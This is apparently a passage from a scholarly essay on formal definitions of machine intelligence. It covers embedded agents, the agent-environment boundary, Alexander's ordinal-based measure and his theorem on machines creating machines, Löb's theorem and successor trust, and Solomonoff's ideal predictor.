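Logic doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about its own behaviour, and takes the $5 if it proves that this pays more. Consider the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The second half would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its "if" clause is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. This fact can itself be proved, so by Löb's theorem the statement can be too. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

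### Orseau and Ring's measure

Orseau and Ring start by combining Legg's measure, which averages success over a weighted range of environments, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of *bounded optimality*, where the goal is to find the best program that a particular computer can run. Russell's programs get a fixed amount of time per turn, say a hundredth of a second. If a program hasn't chosen an action by then, the computer uses a default.

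In the combined model, a program has a limited number of computing steps per turn and a limited memory, which holds both its code and its notes. Each turn it outputs an action and the program that will run next, so it can rewrite itself. A utility function $u$ scores each history between 0 and 1, and weights $\gamma_t$ that add up to 1 determine how much each turn counts. The best program has the highest expected sum of weighted scores.

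The next step, *space embedding*, puts the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent can only propose its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have. That could be the proposed program, a version that a technician has edited, or garbage. The environment can also write information directly into the agent's memory, so the model no longer needs separate observations. At this stage, an outside machine with unlimited speed still runs the program.

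*Space-time embedding* removes the outside machine, and the environment runs the program as well. The definition becomes

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, and $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at time $t$. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of those contents, given what came before. The designers choose only $\pi_1$, whose length they limit to $\tilde l$ bits. The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

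Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", which moving patterns called gliders can destroy. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Suppose only the next four steps count, each with a weight of a quarter. A square whose heart always survives exactly two steps scores 0.5. A square that dodges the gliders for all four steps with probability 0.7, and otherwise loses its heart at once, scores 0.7.

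This measure can give different scores to two programs with the same policy, because one may be slower or easier to damage. It therefore accounts for the scarce resources that Wang wanted in the definition. A realistic limit on program length also excludes the gigantic lookup table that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent.

But it is doubtful that the formula measures intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. In the Game of Life, for example, a two-by-two block of live cells in an empty region lasts forever without doing anything. If the heart is such a block, and $\rho$ makes empty surroundings likely, the block gets nearly the top score. One could choose a more dangerous world or a more demanding utility function, but then those choices, rather than the formula, would mostly determine what the score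 measures. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in.

The formula also avoids Emmy's problem instead of solving it, because it compares initial programs from outside, as Alexei compares button presses. Orseau and Ring accept that the only genuine choice is made by whatever produces the initial program, such as its programmers. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

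### Universes that include the agent

A less drastic approach keeps the alternation of actions and observations but has the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, *joint AIXI*, which treats the whole history as one sequence to predict. They consider an environment where the reward equals the last action, either 0 or 1. An adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's predictor never converges to the right reward. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this problem in deterministic environments. Without rescaling, Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI, which picks its own actions, would ever produce a sequence that causes it.

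*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach further. It defines a *universe* $\lambda$ as a probability distribution over joint histories of agent and environment. After a history $h$, the agent's next action has probability $\lambda(a_t \mid h)$, and the observation and reward that follow have probability $\lambda(e_t \mid h\,a_t)$. The agent weights universes much as AIXI weights environments, except that when it acts, it also raises the weights of universes that made the action likely. AIXI doesn't do this because it treats its own actions as inputs and doesn't predict them.

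The objective is still the expected sum of discounted rewards, but now the agent's action can be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. An agent that thinks its twin is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever the agent itself does, expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. An embedded agent that is sure its twin will make the same choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers dispute whether that is rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the twin's.

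Meulemans and colleagues also list what a theory of embedded universal intelligence should provide. The agent should consider all computable policies, environments and universes. Any policy and environment it considers should together form a universe it considers. The policies should include that of an agent that plans by weighing all these universes, so that the agent can consider the universe it is actually in. AIXI fails this last requirement because it isn't computable. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device, and with a related construction of their own.

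They also avoid the division by zero in the $5 example by requiring the agent to give every possible action a nonzero probability. Their agent is part of its world in the sense that it predicts itself as part of it, but they leave out the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy, for example by damaging its code.

### An agent that the world simulates

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start with the world instead. The "big world hypothesis" is the idea that the world is bigger than any agent, so the agent should keep adapting and not settle on a fixed solution. Their *universal-local environment* can simulate any algorithm, and each small part of it changes by the same rule, based on a finite neighbourhood around it. The Game of Life is an example. An agent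 is a finite region of this environment with an internal state, inputs and outputs. A finite region can store only so much, so the paper does not need to assume the agent's limits separately.

They propose that such an agent should seek *interactivity*, which they define as

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

where $b$ is the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs together. The first term is the Kolmogorov complexity of its next $T$ steps, and the second is what remains of that complexity for someone who knows its past. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero because its behaviour is simple. One that acts at random also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

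Lewandowski and colleagues propose a thesis, which they admit is speculative, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation. One counterexample is a machine that repeatedly plays the same recording of a million coin tosses. After the first pass, its next million outputs are complex but fully predictable from its past, so it scores about a million bits without adapting to anything. Their practical version of the measure handles this case better because it compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen one, and the difference disappears once the learning predictor has learned the recording.

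Despite its name, interactivity doesn't require anything outside the agent. In one experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, which makes it a closed system by the definitions used here. Neural networks made of purely linear layers sustained interactivity, and did so better with more layers, whereas interactivity collapsed in networks with a common non-linear step (ReLU).

### Whether the boundary is only a description

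If the world computes the agent, someone has to say where the agent ends. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) observes that in a simple program it may be unclear which lines of code are the agent and which are the environment. The choice has mathematical consequences. Suppose the warehouse has software that turns camera pictures into stock counts. Counted as part of the environment, it sends the agent numbers, and counted as part of the agent, it receives pictures. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that such a choice can change an agent's value function, the reward it expects from each situation, and so can change what theorists are able to guarantee about the same system. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every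 environment into an agent. (Legg and Hutter's model isn't quite so symmetrical, since only one side receives rewards.)

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame. The frame includes choices about where the system's boundary lies and what counts as causing an action, pursuing a goal and adapting.

The claim that intelligence requires interaction is harder to defend if the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn anywhere. For the program that prints theorems in an empty room, it could be drawn between the processor and the memory. The processor writes to the memory and later reads back what it wrote, so its actions affect what it observes next. Almost every computer would then interact with something, and the requirement would exclude almost no computers. A boundary around the whole universe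 would leave nothing outside to interact with, so nothing would meet the requirement for intelligence.

The claim becomes meaningful again once someone fixes the boundary between agent and environment. Speed is also relative in this way, since a passenger can in fact be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. If the boundary is the walls of the room, the theorem-printer in fact receives nothing. But the choice of boundary then affects the score. If the warehouse's route planner counts as part of the environment, the remaining agent may only have to pass on the planner's suggestions, and a trivial policy would score very well.

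Some researchers think the boundary between agent and environment exists independently of the observer. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depended on the frame of reference, it would be a property of the perspective and not of the system. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests a stricter definition, under which an agent must define and maintain its own stable causal borders. A living cell seems to fit because it keeps up its own membrane, but the warehouse program may not, since technicians maintain its server. Requiring such borders might therefore exclude many of the machines that definitions of intelligence are supposed to cover.

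### The separated model as an approximation

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything that can affect the agent's internal state over some number of steps arrives through its inputs, then the embedded agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy interacting with an environment it only partly observes. In that case the separated model is exact, even though the world computes the agent. Many regions could meet this condition, so it doesn't pick out a single correct boundary, but we can use it to test a proposed one. A chess program comes close to meeting it, because the game affects the computer's memory only through the moves the program receives as input.

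The separated model is also easier to use. Orseau and Ring concede that for AI with a narrow purpose, their framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the interaction loop and makes the agent's actions harder to reason about. Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions separately. An agent also doesn't need a theory of its own workings to avoid harm. If minor collisions slow the server and late orders reduce the reward, a program can learn to keep forklifts away from the server without representing itself as a program.

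An agent can learn that way only from warnings it survives, and its first collision could be fatal. The approximation is also poor for a program that can edit its own code or buy more computing time, because its most important actions may be the ones that change how it makes choices.

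## The view that knowledge alone can measure intelligence

Theorists of embedded agents give the environment a larger part in intelligence than Legg and Hutter did, whereas Alexander removes it. His agents perform no actions and make no observations. He identifies each agent with the set of facts it knows, and scores it by how far it can count beyond the finite numbers. He accepts that this is a heavy idealisation, but argues that without such simplifications nobody could prove much about how agents compare.

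### Counting past the infinite with programs

*Ordinals* are numbers for positions in an ordered list, including lists that never end. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$ (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on, and $\omega\cdot 2$ comes after all of those. Alexander's results depend on the fact that anyone counting down through the ordinals must stop after finitely many steps. From $\omega$, for example, the first step down must land on a finite number, such as a billion, and only finitely many steps can follow.

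Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program is an *ordinal notation* if everything it prints is an ordinal notation, and it then names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs name. This definition refers to itself, but it has a starting point in the program "End", which stops without printing anything and so meets the condition automatically. "End" names 0, the smallest ordinal.

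| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | $0$ |
| `Print('End')` | `End` | $1$ |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | `Print('End')` | $2$ |
| A loop that starts with `End` and keeps wrapping the latest program in another `Print` | Every program in the series above, forever | $\omega$ |
| A program that prints the text of the loop | The loop | $\omega+1$ |

A similar loop that starts from the program for $\omega$ names $\omega\cdot 2$, and a program that keeps writing such loops names $\omega^2$. With more ingenuity one can reach $\omega^\omega$, and later $\epsilon_0$ (epsilon-nought), the first ordinal that satisfies $\epsilon_0 = \omega^{\epsilon_0}$. There is no last notation, and no program prints all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print its own text, and the ordinal it names would be greater than itself.

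Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, reaches the same definition by asking what it means for an AGI (an artificial general intelligence, which can attempt any reasonable task) to write another AGI. A program that prints programs shows only an ability to write programs. A program that prints program-printing programs goes one level further, but still doesn't amount to an AGI that writes AGIs. Alexander ends this series by defining a kind of program that prints members of its own kind. The parallel with AGIs is loose, since the program "End" belongs to this kind but prints nothing.

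### The measure

The ordinal measure gives an agent $X$ the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which $X$ knows a notation:

$$|X| = \min\{\alpha : \alpha > |p| \text{ for every } p \text{ that } X \text{ knows to be a notation}\}.$$

An agent that recognises no notations scores 0. An agent that knows only that the first three programs in the table are notations scores 3, leaving aside what else it could deduce. An agent that recognises every finite notation scores $\omega$, and one that also recognises the loop scores $\omega+1$. The measure can therefore distinguish a theorem-printer in an empty room from a program that prints nothing, if some of the theorems are about notations.

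Alexander's agents know only true things. They know every logical tautology, and if they know $A$ and "if $A$ then $B$", they know $B$. Because a Turing machine can list everything such an agent knows, the agent's score is always a *computable* ordinal, meaning that some program is a notation for it. For his main theorem, Alexander also assumes that the agents know that any program whose outputs are all notations is itself a notation. They can accept this rule as a fact about some set of programs without understanding what notations are.

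Alexander also gives a reason to prefer ordinals to real numbers. In the example, a master designer spends eternity building assistants, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the designer. If every improvement adds at least 1 to a real-number score, the assistants must eventually overtake the designer, whatever its score. Alexander sees no reason why this should be so. On the ordinal scale, the assistants can score 1, 2, 3 and so on forever while the designer scores $\omega$.

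### Whether climbing takes intelligence

Alexander argues that naming large ordinals draws on abilities central to intelligence, unlike a narrow skill such as reciting digits of pi. A reader of the first three rows of the table has to spot the pattern, and then needs some creativity and a general idea to replace the endless series with one loop. They can then keep wrapping the loop in `Print` commands, but they won't reach $\omega\cdot 2$ until they generalise again. Alexander says that any agent that has found a notation by certain techniques can reuse them, so an agent that wants to get clearly ahead of the others has to invent a new technique. He conjectures that each such invention takes more intelligence than the ones before it.

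Alexander compares the ordinals to a ladder. A ladder with a low top rung would be a poor test, because everyone who reached the top would get the same score. IQ tests have a related weakness when people use them on machines, since for any particular test a programmer can write a program that excels at it but is otherwise unintelligent. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a measure with infinitely many levels, but some agents can climb them all. On Alexander's ladder, every agent has a rung it can't reach, because no program can list all the notations for the ordinals and nothing else.

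But an agent can reach a high place on the ladder without working out any notations itself. Suppose somebody copies a notation for a very large ordinal out of a logic textbook and writes a simple program that starts from the statement "this is a notation" and prints whatever follows from it. The program scores above that ordinal. Since every agent's score is a computable ordinal, some simple program of this sort outranks any given agent. This brings back Legg and Hutter's question about whether a library is intelligent. A library isn't one of Alexander's agents, because books don't draw conclusions, but a library with a simple deduction program attached could be. The ladder argument is more convincing for agents that found their notations unaided, but the measure doesn't require that.

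### From a real agent to a list of facts

Real agents act and observe, and their knowledge changes as they do. Alexander's experiment, in which the agent's senses are severed, is meant to turn such an agent into one that his measure can score. The agent is ordered to utter every fact it knows that can be expressed in one formal language. This language can express what a program prints, whether a program is a notation, and what a given agent knows. The agent may reason in any way it likes, and may rely on its professor's word, as long as it utters only conclusions that the language can express.

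The order also refers to itself, because "Agent 5 knows that this program is a notation" means that Agent 5 would utter this fact if it received the same order and then lost all its senses. Suppose Agent 4 hears that a professor has told Agent 5 about $\epsilon_0$, and that Agent 5 trusts the professor. Agent 4 can then utter that Agent 5 knows a notation for $\epsilon_0$. If Agent 4 doesn't trust Agent 5, it needn't utter that the notation is genuine.

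Alexander admits that some agents would misbehave. An agent might state that "1 = 0" out of spite, demand that its senses be restored, or run out of memory before it drew an obvious conclusion. An honest agent might trust a dishonest one and repeat its errors. The measure scores only agents that behave well, and only as they are at the time of the experiment, because an agent left in the world would go on learning.

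The experiment needs a little interaction, since the agent has to hear an order, understand it and carry it out. Legg and Hutter chose rewards to avoid relying on agents to understand and follow orders. Alexander allows that the order might have to include a definition of ordinals, as some very intelligent people have never heard of them. But the exchange happens once, and nothing the agent says affects what it receives afterwards. The experimenter needs the exchange to find out the score, which depends only on what the agent knows.

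### Why a lone creator outranks its product

The measure's main use is in Alexander's theorem about machines that design other machines. Alexander says that $X$ *totally endorses* $Y$ if $X$ knows $Y$'s code and knows that $Y$ is truthful, meaning that everything $Y$ knows is true. The theorem is that $X$ then scores higher than $Y$.

1. Imagine that $Y$ spends eternity listing the programs it knows to be notations. $Y$ is itself a program, so some program $P$ prints exactly this list.
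2. $X$ knows $Y$'s code, so $X$ can write $P$. It can paste $Y$'s code into a general program that imitates an agent under orders to make such a list.
3. $X$ knows that $Y$ is truthful, so it knows that $P$ prints only notations.
4. A program that prints only notations is a notation. $X$ knows this rule, so it knows that $P$ is a notation.
5. $P$ names the smallest ordinal greater than everything on $Y$'s list, and by definition that is $Y$'s score. $X$'s score has to be greater than any ordinal for which $X$ knows a notation, so $|X| > |P| = |Y|$.

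Suppose $Y$ recognises every finite notation but has never thought of the loop, so it scores $\omega$. $P$ then prints all the finite notations and names $\omega$. Since $X$ knows that $P$ is a notation, $X$ scores at least $\omega+1$. The converse of the theorem is false, since one agent can outrank another without knowing the other's code or knowing that the other is truthful.

The proof is correct on its assumptions, but it fits poorly with the ladder argument. $X$ outscores $Y$ by quoting $Y$'s code, without needing to understand any of $Y$'s cleverest notations. The last step up takes no new idea, because the same method works on any agent that $X$ can endorse. If $Y$ had invented ten brilliant techniques and $X$ none, $X$ would still score higher. So the theorem shows that $X$ can name a larger ordinal, which is weaker evidence that $X$ has more of the creativity the ladder was meant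 to test.

### Chains of creators

If $X_1$ creates $X_2$, which creates $X_3$, and so on, and each totally endorses the next, their scores fall at every step. Ordinals can't fall forever, so the chain must end. Alexander draws two corollaries, that no infinite sequence of agents can have ever-lower scores and that no infinite sequence of agents can each totally endorse the next. The second doesn't involve the measure, so even someone who thinks that ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence has to accept it as a fact about these idealised agents. Alexander also stresses that "intelligence" is only his name for the measure.

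The second corollary resembles the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which says that there can't be an infinite line of organisms in which each is the lone parent of the next. Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight had noticed that even plants that seem to fertilise only themselves occasionally cross with others, for instance when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. In Alexander's version for machines, an infinite line of truthful AGIs must include some with several creators, provided that each creator knows its product to be truthful and that a lone creator always knows its product's code. He speculates that researchers who want robust AGIs should build a variety of them that can collaborate, and that those who worry about losing control could limit the variety, perhaps to a single AGI.

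The law puts no limit on how long the chain can be. As far as the scores go, an agent at $\omega+1$ could create one at $\omega$, which could create one at a trillion, and a trillion more generations could follow. Alexander compares this with a mathematical game in which a hydra grows new heads as the player cuts them off and seems to get bigger, yet always dies in the end. The theorem does rule out a rise in score at any step, including the first.

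Logicians have a parallel result about formal theories, which are sets of axioms together with everything that follows from them. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) ranks one theory above another if it proves that the other is sound, meaning that the other proves no false $\Pi^1_1$ statements. These statements can make claims about all sets of numbers at once, and "This program is an ordinal notation" is an example. The paper proves that among theories above a certain basic strength, no infinite sequence of sound theories runs downwards in this ranking. For a large class of theories, a theory's place in the ranking also equals its *proof-theoretic ordinal*, the usual measure of its strength. This supports the idea that ordinals track mathematical strength, and the result does not depend on any view about machine intelligence.

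The result depends on how much each theory has to prove about the truth of the next. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is right about every $\Sigma_1$ statement, roughly a statement that some mechanical search eventually succeeds. Alexander acknowledges such chains but argues that they exist only for weaker languages, so they don't apply to AGIs that understand stronger ones. That seems right about his own theorem, but an AGI could understand the stronger language and still prove only that its successor is right about the simpler statements. A designer that cares about whether its successor's searches succeed may not need to prove anything more.

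### Ways around the theorem

Alexander considers several ways a creator might escape the theorem, the simplest of which is chance. Suppose $X$ uses random numbers to choose among $k$ possible designs and doesn't know which one it built. If $X$ knows the product is truthful, it must know that all $k$ designs are truthful, since otherwise it couldn't rule out having built an untruthful one. The proof then applies to each design separately, so all of them score below $X$.

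The objection that $X$ may be unable to run $Y$'s code in any reasonable time also fails, because the proof only requires $X$ to paste the code into another program and reason about the result. A programmer in a functional language such as Haskell can similarly combine two functions without executing either. However, this means that $X$ gets credit for knowing that $P$ is a notation even if $X$ could never work out a single line of what $P$ prints.

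The possibility that $Y$ learns from the world is harder to dismiss. Alexander proposes telling $X$ what $Y$ has observed, but this changes $X$ as well. Suppose a mathematician tells $Y$ about an ordinal far above any that $X$ can name. If $X$ also hears about it and has good reason to trust the mathematician, $X$ can still endorse $Y$ and rank above it. If $X$ hears nothing, the theorem no longer applies, and $Y$ may well outrank $X$. Alexander's reply therefore preserves the ranking only if the designer keeps up with what its product learns.

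A creator can also print a copy of itself, which has the same score. Alexander argues that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the creator can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know the same about itself, and the logician William Reinhardt proved that an idealised machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. In Alexander's terms, no agent totally endorses itself. An endless line of identical copies is therefore possible, as long as no agent in the line knows that the next one is truthful. The theorem also covers self-modification if we treat the modified agent as $Y$. If an agent knows its new code and knows that the new version is truthful, the new version must have a lower score than the old one.

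Alexander himself points out the largest gap. Suppose $X$ and $X'$ build $Y$ together, and each writes half of the code and hides it from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust $Y$, but neither knows its whole code, so neither can carry out the second step of the proof. $Y$ may then outrank both parents. The secrecy only prevents each parent from naming the ordinal that would put it ahead, without making $Y$ more capable. If a single ancestor made both $X$ and $X'$ and can infer $Y$'s code and truthfulness from theirs, $Y$ must still score below that ancestor. The need for secrecy also suggests that an AGI convinced that nothing else exists would have trouble reproducing well, since it would have nobody to keep secrets from.

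Alexander's most important concession is that $Y$ can score lower than $X$ and still do better in environments where time matters, because it may run faster, possibly so much faster that $X$ could never simulate it. Descendants may also seem better at solving problems at first. He holds only that without outside help their knowledge must degenerate. This is compatible with most of what people fear or hope from an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines build ever more capable machines. A line of machines could improve at engineering, persuasion and running warehouses for a very long time while each one named smaller ordinals than its parent. The theorem is evidence against such an explosion only if naming smaller ordinals eventually hurts performance elsewhere, which Alexander doesn't show.

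### Whether a designer can know that its successor is truthful

The theorem also requires $X$ to know that $Y$ is truthful. Alexander argues that a designer who wants an intelligent product should make sure it believes no falsehoods, at least in mathematics. But a designer can want a truthful product without knowing that it has one, and Löb's theorem, the result that led an embedded agent to take the smaller banknote, severely restricts this knowledge.

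Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains the difficulty with a machine $M$ that reasons within a formal system $S$ and may take a certain action only after it has verified a sentence $A$. To save effort, $M$ builds an assistant that reasons within the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved $A$. Surprisingly, $M$ still can't act. The report establishes that $S$ proves $A$, and to get from there to $A$ itself, $M$ needs the principle

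$$\mathrm{Prov}_S(A) \rightarrow A,$$

which means "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$". By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove the principle only for sentences that it can prove anyway. So $M$ has to ask for the proof and check it line by line, although it knows beforehand how the check will turn out. It can't fully trust itself either. $M$ might find a short argument that a proof of $A$ exists and be unable to act on it because the proof itself is astronomically long.

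This problem extends beyond theorem-proving machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own knowledge.

Löb's theorem changes how we should read Alexander's theorem. If $X$ and $Y$ both reason by formal proof, $X$ can't prove that a successor is truthful if it uses all of $X$'s own axioms and rules, only if it is weaker in some respect. Alexander assumes that $X$ knows $Y$ to be truthful, which already excludes the successors that might equal or outrank $X$. Alexander's theorem therefore looks more like a limit on what a lone machine can build and prove completely truthful than a limit on what it can build at all. For example, any program that has its own code can build its equal by copying that code, even if it can't prove the copy completely truthful.

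Letting $M$ act when it learns that $S$ proves $A$ would solve the problem of the assistant but leave others. $M$ might know that it can prove a statement about each number separately and still be unable to prove it for all numbers at once. As a partial repair, Weaver adds a term, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. To avoid paradox, Weaver leaves out the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. An agent would need that principle to endorse its equal in Alexander's sense, so the repair gives $M$ a form of self-trust without contradicting Alexander's theorem.

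Designers can also settle for less than proof. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning well. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one can't foresee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announced a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares and described such reasoning as vital for machines that might improve themselves far beyond human intelligence.

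In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. This definition doesn't mention truth. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They consider an agent that chooses whichever response to its present situation has the highest expected utility under the beliefs it held before observing anything. Their proofs, which they present as sketches, show that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if two assumptions hold. Utility must depend only on how the agent effectively behaves, and the agent's separate choices must not work against each other. They call the result "not very satisfying" because the second assumption comes close to stipulating that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

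These weaker forms of trust do not satisfy Alexander's premise. If $X$ is 99 per cent sure that $Y$ is truthful, $X$ can conclude from the third step of the proof only that $P$ is very probably a notation, and the theorem does not establish whether $X$ or $Y$ ranks higher. The same is true if $X$ proves some useful facts about $Y$ without proving that $Y$ is always right. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a self-modifying system should accept only changes that come with proofs, which makes it possible to prove some properties of the system as a whole. The warehouse program might prove that its next version will never send two forklifts down the same aisle. Such guarantees are useful, and a machine could pass them down a line of successors with far less than total endorsement.

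### Wang's objection

Alexander cites Pei Wang for the objection that an intelligent system is much more than a set of known facts. Wang made the point in 2007, before the measure existed, against philosophers such as J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can match the human mind. Wang replies in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* that Gödel's theorem is about axiomatic systems. Such a system has fixed axioms, its rules lead only from truths to truths, and it never contradicts itself. All of its knowledge is there from the start. He argues that an intelligent system, by contrast, is open. It takes in knowledge from its environment, draws plausible conclusions that later evidence may overturn, and may hold conflicting beliefs. It may answer a question poorly at first and better after some training.

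Alexander accepts most of this. He agrees that an agent in the world should not be identified with the set of facts it knows, and he introduced the isolation experiment for that reason. He replies that mathematical knowledge is still one important aspect of intelligence. An AGI that could attempt any well-defined task could attempt to name ordinals, so we can learn something about it from the measure, though "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He points out that IQ has the same limitation, since two people can each be better at different things, yet psychologists still find the scores worth studying. Even Wang leaves room for such a measure, because he allows that an open system may contain axiomatic parts.

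This is a good answer to the complaint that the measure is too narrow, but a weaker one to Wang's point that intelligent systems make mistakes and correct them. The fixed language helps a little, because a false belief it can't express, such as one about tomorrow's deliveries, doesn't count against an agent. But the measure applies only to agents that are never wrong about anything the language can express. A mathematician who has correctly named a thousand enormous ordinals but also believes that one faulty program is a notation gets no score, while a less able colleague who stops at $\omega$ without making a mistake gets one.

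Ignoring false claims and counting only true ones would not solve the problem, because a program that declared every program to be a notation would then outrank all of Alexander's truthful agents. Its true claims would include every notation. Penalizing errors would also be difficult, because no mechanical procedure can list exactly the correct answers.

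## The view that prediction and fixed questions are enough

Some theorists define intelligence by prediction, and others by answers to a *fixed test*, one whose questions don't depend on earlier answers. Predictions are easier to mark than claims about ordinals. If someone predicts that the lamp will be on next, anyone can check, and a forecaster who is often wrong gets a low score.

### The case for leaving action out

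The main argument for leaving action out of the definition is that reasoning happens inside a system, and action is only one way to reveal it, as a written answer can too. For example, a chess commentator watching a match on a screen might see a winning line that both players have missed, even though she can't touch the pieces and the players can't hear her. If the organisers later let her play and she won, she would only be displaying an ability she already had.

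Supporters of predictive definitions also argue, as Chen presents their case, that definitions mentioning goals and environments mostly fail to specify how an agent reaches its goals. They say prediction explains this, because an agent can forecast what each action would lead to and choose accordingly. Without forecasts, it would in effect act at random. Even AIXI is a planner built on top of a general predictor.

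Scoring success can also reward things other than intelligence. In Stanford's marshmallow experiment, children could eat a treat at once or wait and get more. Chen argues that a score based on reward at each moment favours the greedy child, while a score based on the final total can't distinguish a child who foresaw the result from one who was lucky. Neither score is a fair comparison if a child dislikes marshmallows. The first two points hardly affect Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts total reward and averages over so many environments that luck in any one hardly matters. The point about tastes is harder to answer, because an agent that understood its environment perfectly but didn't care about the reward could get a very low score. Engineers can avoid this problem in a machine by building it to pursue reward, but a person may play a puzzle game for fun and ignore the points.

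Chen also finds definitions based on adaptation too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, some viruses infect several species, and birds migrate partly by instinct, yet few people would call any of this intelligent. Again, the objection works better against a loose notion of "adaptation" than against Legg and Hutter's definition, because a tardigrade would do badly in an environment where it had to discover which of two actions earns a reward. Chen's criticisms haven't yet persuaded most specialists. He cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which 56 per cent of respondents endorsed Wang's definition, a higher share than for any of the other eight definitions.

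### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that serves this view as AIXI serves Legg and Hutter's. The predictor considers every program that could be producing the data. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, and adds up the weights of the rest:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)} .$$

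The sum covers every program whose output begins with the observed sequence $x$, and $M(b \mid x)$ is the probability that the next symbol is $b$.

Suppose an observer watches the lamp while the caretaker works the button, and only four kinds of program exist. The first prints "on" forever. The second repeats "on, on, off". The third prints that pattern twice and then "off" forever. The fourth contains a list of states and prints it, so it needs 4 bits plus one bit for each state. The table gives the weights in units of 1/1024.

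| Program | Length in bits | Weight at the start | After on, on | After on, on, off | After on, on, off, on, on, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "on" | 3 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats "on, on, off" | 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Pattern twice, then "off" | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies a list | 4 + 1 per state | 64 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| **Probability that "on" comes next** | | 86% | 76% | 90% | 93% |

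After two "on" states, the observer expects a third, mainly because "always on" is the shortest program. The third state rules that program out. After six states, the repeating pattern has 32 of the remaining 35 units of weight, and the observer gives "on" a probability of 93 per cent. If "on" comes, the third program is also ruled out, and the observer gives the next "on" a probability of 99 per cent.

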